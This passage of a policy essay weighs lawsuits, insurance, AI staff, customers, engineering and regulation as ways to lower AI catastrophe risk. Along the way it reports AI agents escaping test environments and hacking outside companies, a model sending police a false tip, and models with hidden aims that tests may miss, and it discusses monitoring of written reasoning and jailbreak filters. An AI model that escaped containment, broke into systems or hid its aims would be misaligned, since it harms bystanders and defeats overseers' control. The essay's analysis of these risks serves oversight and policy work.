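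That settlement was less than 0.17 per cent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). But a suit can change what a company does without threatening its survival. If a better filter costs $20 million a year and prevents five deaths that would each have cost $10 million in damages, it saves the developer $50 million. If only one family in ten would have sued and won, it saves $5 million, and a developer that considered only cost would leave it out. Builders before 1910 were in a similar position, because so many families received nothing.

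### The suit to halt frontier development

In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices, and much of its evidence comes from the companies themselves. It cites Amodei's 25 per cent figure and a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments and hacked into another company's platform. It alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the incident.

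Because the nonprofits want a court order rather than money, their case doesn't depend on whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe. But the case looks hard to win. California lets private plaintiffs use this statute only if they have lost money or property. The judge would also have to decide how much danger is too much, when Congress has set no limit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on a small blog, reports that no court had ruled and no defendant had responded by 13 November.

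Even a lawsuit that fails could affect what developers publish. If lawyers can use a company's warnings against it, the company has a reason to write fewer, and outsiders would know less about the risk it was accepting.

### More harm than a developer can pay for

One large verdict could leave a small steel erector judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it caused, but an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for all but enormous harms.

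Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could cause $10 trillion of harm. It could lose at most 5 per cent of what the harm would cost. Suppose also that a precaution would cut the yearly chance of this disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent an expected $100 billion of harm a year but save the developer only $5 billion. If it cost $20 billion a year, it would be worth five times its price, but a developer that considered only its own losses would not pay for it.

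| Developer's value | Possible harm | Largest share the developer could pay | Expected yearly saving to the developer | Expected yearly saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $100 billion | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $500 billion | $10 trillion | 5% | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| $965 billion | $10 trillion | about 10% | about $10 billion | $100 billion |

The last row uses Anthropic's valuation from mid-2026. Even these shares are too high, because a company's market value isn't cash, and few investors would want stock in a company that had just caused a catastrophe. If the harm were human extinction, there would be no court to award damages and nobody to collect them.

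Having limited assets can also give a firm a reason to take more care. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, the victims would take whatever money it had left, so the owners would have lost the money spent on safety anyway. With a 50 per cent chance of such an accident, each dollar spent on safety effectively costs the owners 50 cents. With a 1 per cent chance it costs them 99 cents, so this effect hardly matters for rare disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews this theory and finds strong evidence from pollution cases that firms take less care when they can't pay for the damage.

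AI developers have chosen to race even though a global catastrophe would also harm their own staff and owners, which has always given them a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the courts.

### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove it had been careless, much as New York's Scaffold Law makes owners pay for many falls. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and releasing the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, a category that already includes blasting. This would help victims, who can rarely show what a more careful developer would have done. But it might discourage useful products, since a developer would be liable for all the harm they cause while collecting only part of their benefits. Developers would also owe damages in more cases without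 being any more able to pay them.

Weil's answer to that problem is to charge developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system causes limited damage in a way that could easily have ended in disaster. A court would order the developer to pay for the damage, plus punitive damages for the much greater harm it had risked. In simplified form,

extra damages per case = expected yearly harm that the developer couldn't pay for ÷ expected number of such cases per year

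If the same $500 billion developer runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, it couldn't pay $9.5 trillion of that, so the expected unpaid harm is $9.5 billion a year. If the same conduct leads to two near misses a year, the developer should pay an extra $4.75 billion for each. With one near miss a decade, the extra payment is $95 billion. With one a century, it is $950 billion, which is more than the developer can pay. So the method works only if near misses happen fairly often and well before the disaster.

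The construction industry had warnings of this kind, such as the collapse that came before the one at L'Ambiance Plaza. Under Weil's rule, a court could have made the builder pay for the deaths that the first collapse might have caused, which would have given the builder a strong reason to change its methods.

But a jury would have to choose the figure of one in 1,000. If it chose one in 100 instead, the damages would be ten times as high, and experts would be of little help because their estimates differ by at least that much. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards should exceed nine times the victim's loss. If the victims of a near miss lost $10 million, an extra $4.75 billion would be 475 times that, so Congress or state legislatures might have to create a different kind of penalty. A developer would also have a strong financial reason to hide near misses.

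### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

Insurance can turn a small chance of a huge loss into a yearly bill. If a policy covers $100 billion of harm and the yearly chance of such a loss is one in 1,000, the insurer has to charge at least $100 million a year. A developer that convinces the insurer it has halved the risk might then save $50 million a year, without waiting for an accident.

A judgment-proof developer won't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to protect victims it couldn't otherwise compensate. Trout therefore wants governments to make insurance compulsory, but only for catastrophes, which he defines as losses above $100 million. Ordinary faults need it less because customers can punish a developer for them by leaving, an option that strangers hurt by a disaster don't have. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers.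 If five developers shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would pay $20 billion, even if a rival caused the accident. Every developer would then have a stronger reason to care how the others behave than it has in the current race.

Trout would bar a developer from meeting the insurance requirement with an insurer it owned alone, since no outsider would then have money at stake. His employer sells AI insurance and so has an interest in compulsory cover, although he writes that the company did not pay for the research.

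Nuclear power has used compulsory insurance for decades. In the United States, a 1957 law caps an operator's liability for radiation damage at the most insurance the industry can get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The owner of each reactor buys a policy, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Under the international Paris Convention, private insurers provide at least €700 million, the country concerned €500 million and other member countries €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

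*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), an earlier paper by the same author, proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit, and victims could sue only them, not other firms involved. The system would also cover near misses, events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for years over which events qualify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises the same difficulty over what counts as an "AI incident".

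The bigger problem is that the nuclear pool is too small. Its $16 billion is 0.16 per cent of a worst-case loss of $10 trillion, so the public would still bear almost all of that loss. A cap at that level would also protect a developer far more than bankruptcy would, because a $500 billion company could pay thirty times as much. Any cap for AI would therefore have to be much higher. The nuclear model is worth copying mainly for its shared pool, in which each company has money at risk when another is careless.

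Insurers may be unable to sell that much cover. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose every danger it can think of, but the warning is consistent with the arithmetic.

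### Insurers step back from AI

Until recently, ordinary business policies often paid for AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced three optional clauses that let insurers exclude some of these losses. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest clause excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but it was too early to know how many would use them.

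Insurers worry more about one mistake repeated many times than about a single mistake. In the trade-press article *Arising Out of AI?*, Alan Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods and lead to thousands of identical claims.

AI failures could be harder to insure against than the deaths of ironworkers, who mostly fell one at a time. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It should expect about ten claims a year, and if the accidents are independent, it will get more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 customers instead rely on the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent yearly chance of failing for everyone at once, the average cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer then has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1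 billion, so it has to hold far more money in reserve.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they could push some losses back onto developers, because a business that can't insure itself against a model's mistakes may demand that the developer promise to cover them. Sellers reports that Anthropic has already promised, in some cases, to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit. The exclusions' wording could also cause disputes over which losses AI caused. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers wrote broad exclusions.

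Some British insurers have instead written AI into their policies explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In September, CFC added AI coverage to a policy for intellectual property disputes, after a similar move by Beazley (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). These policies make it clearer who pays, but none comes close to covering a catastrophe.

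### Inspecting without a claims history

The Travelers engineers had few statistics when they wrote their scaffold manual in 1915, but they didn't need a long record of falls to see that a guardrail was missing. Insurers of AI could likewise look for missing safeguards before they have a long record of losses.

Trout's employer, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is trying something similar for AI agents. Its standard has 51 requirements, on matters such as human oversight and keeping an agent's work inside a closed environment. Outside testers attack each system every quarter, and customers of a certified product get insurance through Lloyd's of London. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the software-writing service Lovable became the first coding platform to pass, in August 2026. Stan thinks this makes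 firms more accountable than a voluntary code, because somebody loses money if the controls fail.

The same approach could have caught the open internet connection behind the four break-ins by Claude models. Even without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, an insurer could require a developer to test the connection before each exercise, keep records of what its agents do and report every escape. It could raise the premium or refuse cover if the developer didn't comply.

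An AI model is harder to inspect than a building site, because its hidden aims may not show up in any test, while a missing guardrail is easy to see. METR, which has more expertise than most insurers, wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an inspection goes out of date sooner than it would in a factory.

An insurer also has reason to care only about losses it would have to pay. If its policy has a limit of $1 billion, a $10 trillion disaster costs it no more than a $1 billion accident. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of paying the full limit, its expected loss is $10 million a year, and spending more than that on inspections wouldn't make sense. The insurer would then be nearly as judgment-proof as the developer, and its inspections would protect against large accidents only if the precautions that prevent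 small ones also prevent large ones.

Cybersecurity gives further reason for doubt, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew on it in a 2025 paper about the limits of regulating AI through liability and insurance. Critics of using insurers as regulators have found cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, rewarded box-ticking, or encouraged clients to hide information that could be used in court. Competition among insurers could thus weaken inspections, as bidding weakened safety on building sites. Trout's single insurer would avoid this, but if the developers owned it, they might agree to be lenient with one another.

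### A no-fault scheme for common harms

Frequent but limited AI harms look more like work accidents, so a bargain like workers' compensation, which replaces lawsuits with fixed payments, might suit them.

It would be much harder to show that AI caused a death than it was to show that building work did. When an ironworker fell from a beam, nobody doubted that his work had killed him. But suppose a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at the world rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year. Around 90,000 users would then die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A scheme that paid for every such death would mostly pay for deaths that AI didn't cause, and examining each case would bring back much of the cost and delay of a lawsuit.

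Damage by autonomous agents would be a better place to start. If an agent breaks into a company's computers or sends money to the wrong account, there is usually a record of what it did, and the victim may have had nothing to do with it. Suppose agents caused 10,000 such incidents a year at an average cost of $50,000. The scheme would need $500 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford. It could charge each developer according to the cost of its own incidents, as experience rating does. A developer responsible for $200 million of the total would save $100 million a year by halving the damage its agents caused.

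The charge might work better on AI developers than it did on coal owners. Coal owners couldn't watch every miner, and a developer can't watch every customer, but it can protect all its customers by correcting a model once. Customers might be less careful with their agents if someone else paid for the damage, so the scheme should probably leave them with part of the loss when they ignore basic precautions.

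In return, developers would probably ask for fixed limits on payments, no punitive damages for the harms covered, and one national system in place of suits in many states. Employers accepted workers' compensation only after courts and legislatures had weakened their legal defences and their insurance had become more expensive. OpenAI faces similar claims in nine states and may be nearing that point, but developers that expect to win or settle cheaply have little reason to bargain yet.

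AI developers might also ask for protection from lawsuits over catastrophes. That would be a bad trade for the public, because liability is already weakest for catastrophes. Congress could instead limit the bargain to a list of common harms and leave everything else to the courts.

Charging developers for their incidents would give them a reason to conceal some, just as experience rating gives employers a reason to conceal injuries. But victims would have a reason to report incidents if they had a right to payment. If affected companies could have claimed a fixed sum, one might have reported one of the four Claude break-ins before Anthropic found it.

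## Could AI staff, customers, engineers or governments lower it?

Government rules seem the most plausible way to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, because only they can bind every developer. So far, though, AI companies' own researchers have done more than any law to delay a model. Better engineering will probably prevent many ordinary accidents. Customers seem the least likely to help prevent the worst accidents.

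### Staff with scarce skills

The building workers in Las Vegas won their demands in a day because they knew about the danger, delay was expensive, and the contractor couldn't quickly replace 7,000 people. Leading AI researchers are in an even stronger position. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best of them has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They can also see how a model behaves before the public does, whereas nobody told the men on the Quebec Bridge that its steel was buckling.

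In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, but they gave up little by agreeing, because the employees were petitioning rather than striking.

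People can believe that AI has a high chance of killing them and still work at an AI company. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed some of his claims. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Spread evenly over the decade, that is at least 1.05 per cent a year, almost exactly the rate at which accidents killed union ironworkers in 1911-12.

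Staff pressure seems to have changed some decisions at OpenAI. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. A later version, GPT-6.2, was public by early December, so the delay lasted ten weeks at most. Curi reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation, though OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Political pressure was growing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved by themselves. In October the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

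Union organising at AI companies has mostly not been about the risk of losing control of a model. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to trigger a recognition ballot at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 staff would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), or 1,200 according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). The organisers object mainly to military uses of DeepMind's technology and want a right to refuse some projects. The company says it has acted in good faith. An engineer left in October over the same issue (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). A right to refuse military work wouldn't make a model less likely to escape its developer's control. But a union that won it could later ask for a right to refuse unsafe work of other kinds, much as the ironworkers'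 union turned to safety only after decades of bargaining over pay.

A single employee can also warn the public, though it can be expensive. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and that the dangers employees like Kokotajlo feared weren't illegal. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing such risks.

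AI staff are a weaker check than the ironworkers' union could have been, because the union's members were the men who fell, while staff bear very little of the danger from AI. If an AI catastrophe threatened all eight billion people, the 1,300 who had signed the letter by September would be about one in six million of those at risk. Staff may also lose money by slowing down. Nolan reported that Anthropic's share sale could value the company at close to $2 trillion. At that value, an employee who owned a hundred-thousandth of the company would have $20 million in stock, and would lose $2 million if a long pause cut the share price by a tenth.

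Staff influence may also be temporary. Resignations remove the people most willing to object. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to release a dangerous model and 100 of those 300 quit, the share who would refuse falls from 30 to 22 per cent. Developers are trying to automate AI research, and a company whose models do most of its research will have less need to keep its researchers happy, so staff could lose their leverage just as the models become more dangerous.

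### Customers who ask for safety records

Chemical and oil companies began to screen building contractors because an accident could destroy the companies' own plants. The companies also built often enough for contractors to want future work from them, and could impose the same terms on every bidder.

Large buyers of AI have some of the same reasons to care. A bank loses money if its AI agent pays the wrong account, so it should be willing to pay more for a reliable one. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million a year with a developer that has $50 billion in annual revenue. Together they provide only 2 per cent of that revenue, but if they all insisted on a safety test that cost $50 million, the developer would probably run it to keep $1 billion of business. Certification schemes such as the one Lovable passed give buyers something specific to ask for.

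But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't party to any contract. When AI models broke into outside organisations in 2026, the victims were bystanders, and customers' purchasing terms were unlikely to protect them. A careful buyer is also no better protected than others if another customer uses the same model to help make a weapon. So even a very large customer has little more reason than anyone else to pay for safety against the worst harms.

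In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was a buyer pushing against restrictions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). A California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation in August. Anthropic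 has asked for a rehearing, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute was about how the military could use the models. It shows that a powerful customer can punish a developer for setting limits, which gives other developers a reason to set fewer. The Pentagon presumably wants models that work reliably, so the dispute isn't evidence that it would accept more accidents. The government could use the same buying power to improve safety, for example by refusing to buy from any developer without an outside audit.

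### Safeguards that pay for themselves

Builders adopted bolts and steel floors because these made the work faster or cheaper. They adopted perimeter cables because the cables cost little when designers planned for them. Some AI safeguards have spread for similar reasons.

The most successful method is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which safety researchers helped develop. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. People preferred answers from a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train the original. Developers adopted the method widely because it made a better product, and they would probably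 have done so without any concern for safety.

Other safeguards do little for the customer but have become much cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous weapons information. In tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that added about 1 per cent. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the cost would fall from about $2.4 billion to $100 million, which it might be willing to pay even if it would never have paid the higher price.

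Some precautions are cheap, but nobody took them. Ortutay reports that Irregular, the start-up that ran the tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems, was also running tests in which Meta's and Google's models did the same. The Meta case had the same cause, an open internet connection. One fix at a shared supplier can protect several developers, just as a steel fabricator who punches the cable holes in every column protects crews on many sites.

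But customers pay for good behaviour in ordinary use, while a catastrophe may come from something rare. Nolan writes that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic see no inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though their lapses can do more damage. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times the damage when it does, the expected harm rises by 50 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A model with hidden aims could also please customers for years, so they would not reward a developer for finding and removing those aims.

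Models that write out their reasoning solve more problems, and as a by-product, the written steps help people monitor them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warned that developers could lose this advantage if they changed how they train or design models. Builders who adopted better bolts did not face a similar risk of making frames harder to inspect.

### What governments require

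Safety rules for building had two advantages over the other pressures on contractors. They applied to every bidder, including small firms that insurers hardly influenced, and inspectors could easily check some of them, such as the requirement for four bolts at the foot of a column. The current rules for frontier AI apply to most of the leading developers, but few of these rules are as specific.

| Rule | What developers must do | Main penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
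|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | assess and reduce the gravest risks, report serious incidents | up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Act in force, code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | up to $1 million per violation | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | takes effect in January 2027 |
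| White House accord | set up a safety team, hire an outside auditor, adopt internal standards | none | voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | undergo outside evaluations | a federal court could block a model | a draft that Anthropic plans to revise |

The European Union has the strongest penalties, and since August 2026 its officials have been able to impose them on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still binds it. A developer that signs must define levels of risk in advance and explain which it would accept. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a stated risk tolerance, but the developer chooses the level.

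For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the same company takes in about every ten minutes. The California and New York laws also rely heavily on the framework each developer writes and publishes for itself. Under such a law, a steel erector could have chosen the height at which his men needed harnesses, and the state would have fined him only for breaking his own rule. Developers may respond by making vaguer promises. Publishing the frameworks is still useful, because outsiders can compare them and notice when a company weakens one.

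Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord. It had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

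The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet examined anything. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is also no penalty for missing a date. The vice president has praised working with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, the voluntary audits could be a starting point, much as the steel erection rule began as a draft that contractors and the union had negotiated.

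### The two federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic then circulated its own draft to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it in October.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of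 death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicts that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Building contractors competed in much the same way when nobody set a minimum standard. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Both bills would override California's and New York's frontier AI laws,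 but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research.

There is a reasonable case for requiring a judge's approval, because officials could block a model for political reasons, and Anthropic has already been in court over what one judge found to be government retaliation. But the word "imminent" could rule out the most important cases. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, a judge might well decide that the disaster was not imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*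 (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz thinks a company signals what it would settle for when it circulates such a text.

Even a good federal law on AI would be easier to escape than building rules. A tower has to go up where people will use it, so a contractor can't avoid American safety rules by building it in another country. But a developer can train a model abroad, and people can download some models from anywhere. A government can regulate what companies sell in its own market, as the EU does, but that won't protect it from a dangerous model that someone else releases. Developers will also keep arguing, with some justification, that strict rules help their foreign rivals.

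### Counting incidents as officials count deaths

American officials could not tell which building laws worked until they could count deaths properly. Regulators of AI have the same problem with incidents, and at present they often hear about them late. Ortutay's timeline gives dates for several of the 2026 cases:

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test | May | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | about four months |
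| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September, when the prime minister announced it | 98 days |
| A Claude model sent a false tip about a murder to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October, in a report by Anthropic | 83 days |

New laws may not shorten these delays much. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. None of the three incidents in the table seems to have hurt anybody, so California probably didn't require developers to report them. OSHA missed the earlier collapse involving the builder of L'Ambiance Plaza because of a similar threshold. The European code is better here because it covers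 serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days to report them.

There are no official figures, so researchers have to rely on other sources. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds, logged more than 300 cases of AI systems slipping out of their users' control in July 2026, almost double the number in June. But the observatory relies on reports that users post on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Hugging Face story broke in July, so more people may have been looking for such behaviour and writing about it.

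The observatory's count also has no measure of exposure, such as the hours that AI agents worked. If incidents doubled while agents' working hours tripled, the rate would have fallen by a third. Developers know how long their agents run, so they could report those hours too. Regulators would then have, within a year or two, the kind of rate that was not available for ironworkers until 1992. California is due to begin publishing anonymous yearly summaries of critical incidents in 2027, but "critical incident" is defined so narrowly that the summaries may be nearly empty.

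A reporting law for AI would also need to require developers to search for incidents. A death on a construction site is hard to miss, but Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by going through old records. If a law punishes developers for incidents they find and ignores those they miss, they have a reason not to look. Aviation regulators in several countries reduce this problem by protecting pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, and AI regulators could offer developers similar protection.

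### Waiting for a disaster

Disasters have often led to safety laws that years of separate deaths did not. On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers. The state set up an investigating commission and passed more than thirty labour laws over the next few years. In 1968 an explosion killed 78 coal miners at Farmington, West Virginia, and Congress passed a much stricter mine safety law the following year. Accidents killed 109 union ironworkers in 1911-12, more than died at Farmington, but mostly one or a few at a time, and no comparable law followed.

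AI incidents have already had some effect without killing anyone. The staff letter came about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the White House accord two months after that. The incidents weren't the only cause, because Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft of their bill in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group was calling the draft too weak even then. Still, Hashim thinks politics changed enough over the summer that a bill written for June was out of date by October.

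A moderate disaster could therefore produce much stronger rules, but we can't count on one happening before a catastrophe. The first serious failure of a very capable model might be too large to recover from. Lawmakers also tend to write rules for the accident they have just seen, so several break-ins during tests might lead to good rules on internet connections but none on biological weapons.

### Ranking the drivers

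Governments seem most able to greatly lower the total risk of catastrophe, followed by engineers, staff, lawsuits and insurance, and then customers. This ranking doesn't assume that any of them will.

Governments could lower the risk most because the public faces the combined risk from every developer. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, a rule that halved the risk at all five would cut the total from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent a year, far more than the staff of any one company could achieve by making it safer. A common rule also removes a developer's fear that a careless rival will overtake it, provided the rule covers that rival.

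Engineers come second because a cheap safeguard can spread to rivals and other countries without enforcement. Regulators also need engineers to invent safeguards worth requiring. OSHA could require four bolts per column because builders already knew that four held better than two, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that a highly capable model has no hidden aims.

Staff can act faster than either, but they have influence in only a few companies and may not keep it for long. Lawsuits and insurance rank below them because no developer could pay for the worst harms. Customers are last because they have the least reason to pay for protecting strangers. For ordinary accidents, engineers and customers would probably lead instead, since buyers notice unreliable products and developers gain by fixing them.

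One could reasonably rank engineers first for catastrophes as well. Most of the steep fall in ironworkers' deaths in the 1990s came before the main federal rule on steel erection, and OSHA's first two decades produced no clear improvement in the trade. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will adopt the important precautions before any law requires them. But contractors in the 1990s had several reasons to act early, including insurance premiums, owners' demands and a rule they could see coming. The first two pressures are much weaker for AI developers.

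Judging by what has happened so far, ranking staff first may well be right for the next year or two. In 2026 researchers' objections delayed a model at OpenAI, while no regulator is known to have stopped one anywhere. The federal government prefers voluntary commitments, and Congress hasn't passed either bill. But OpenAI delayed its model for ten weeks at most, and its researchers could do nothing about the models that other companies were training. Their most lasting contribution may be political, if they help to win audits that apply to every company, much as unions helped to write the 1970 act.
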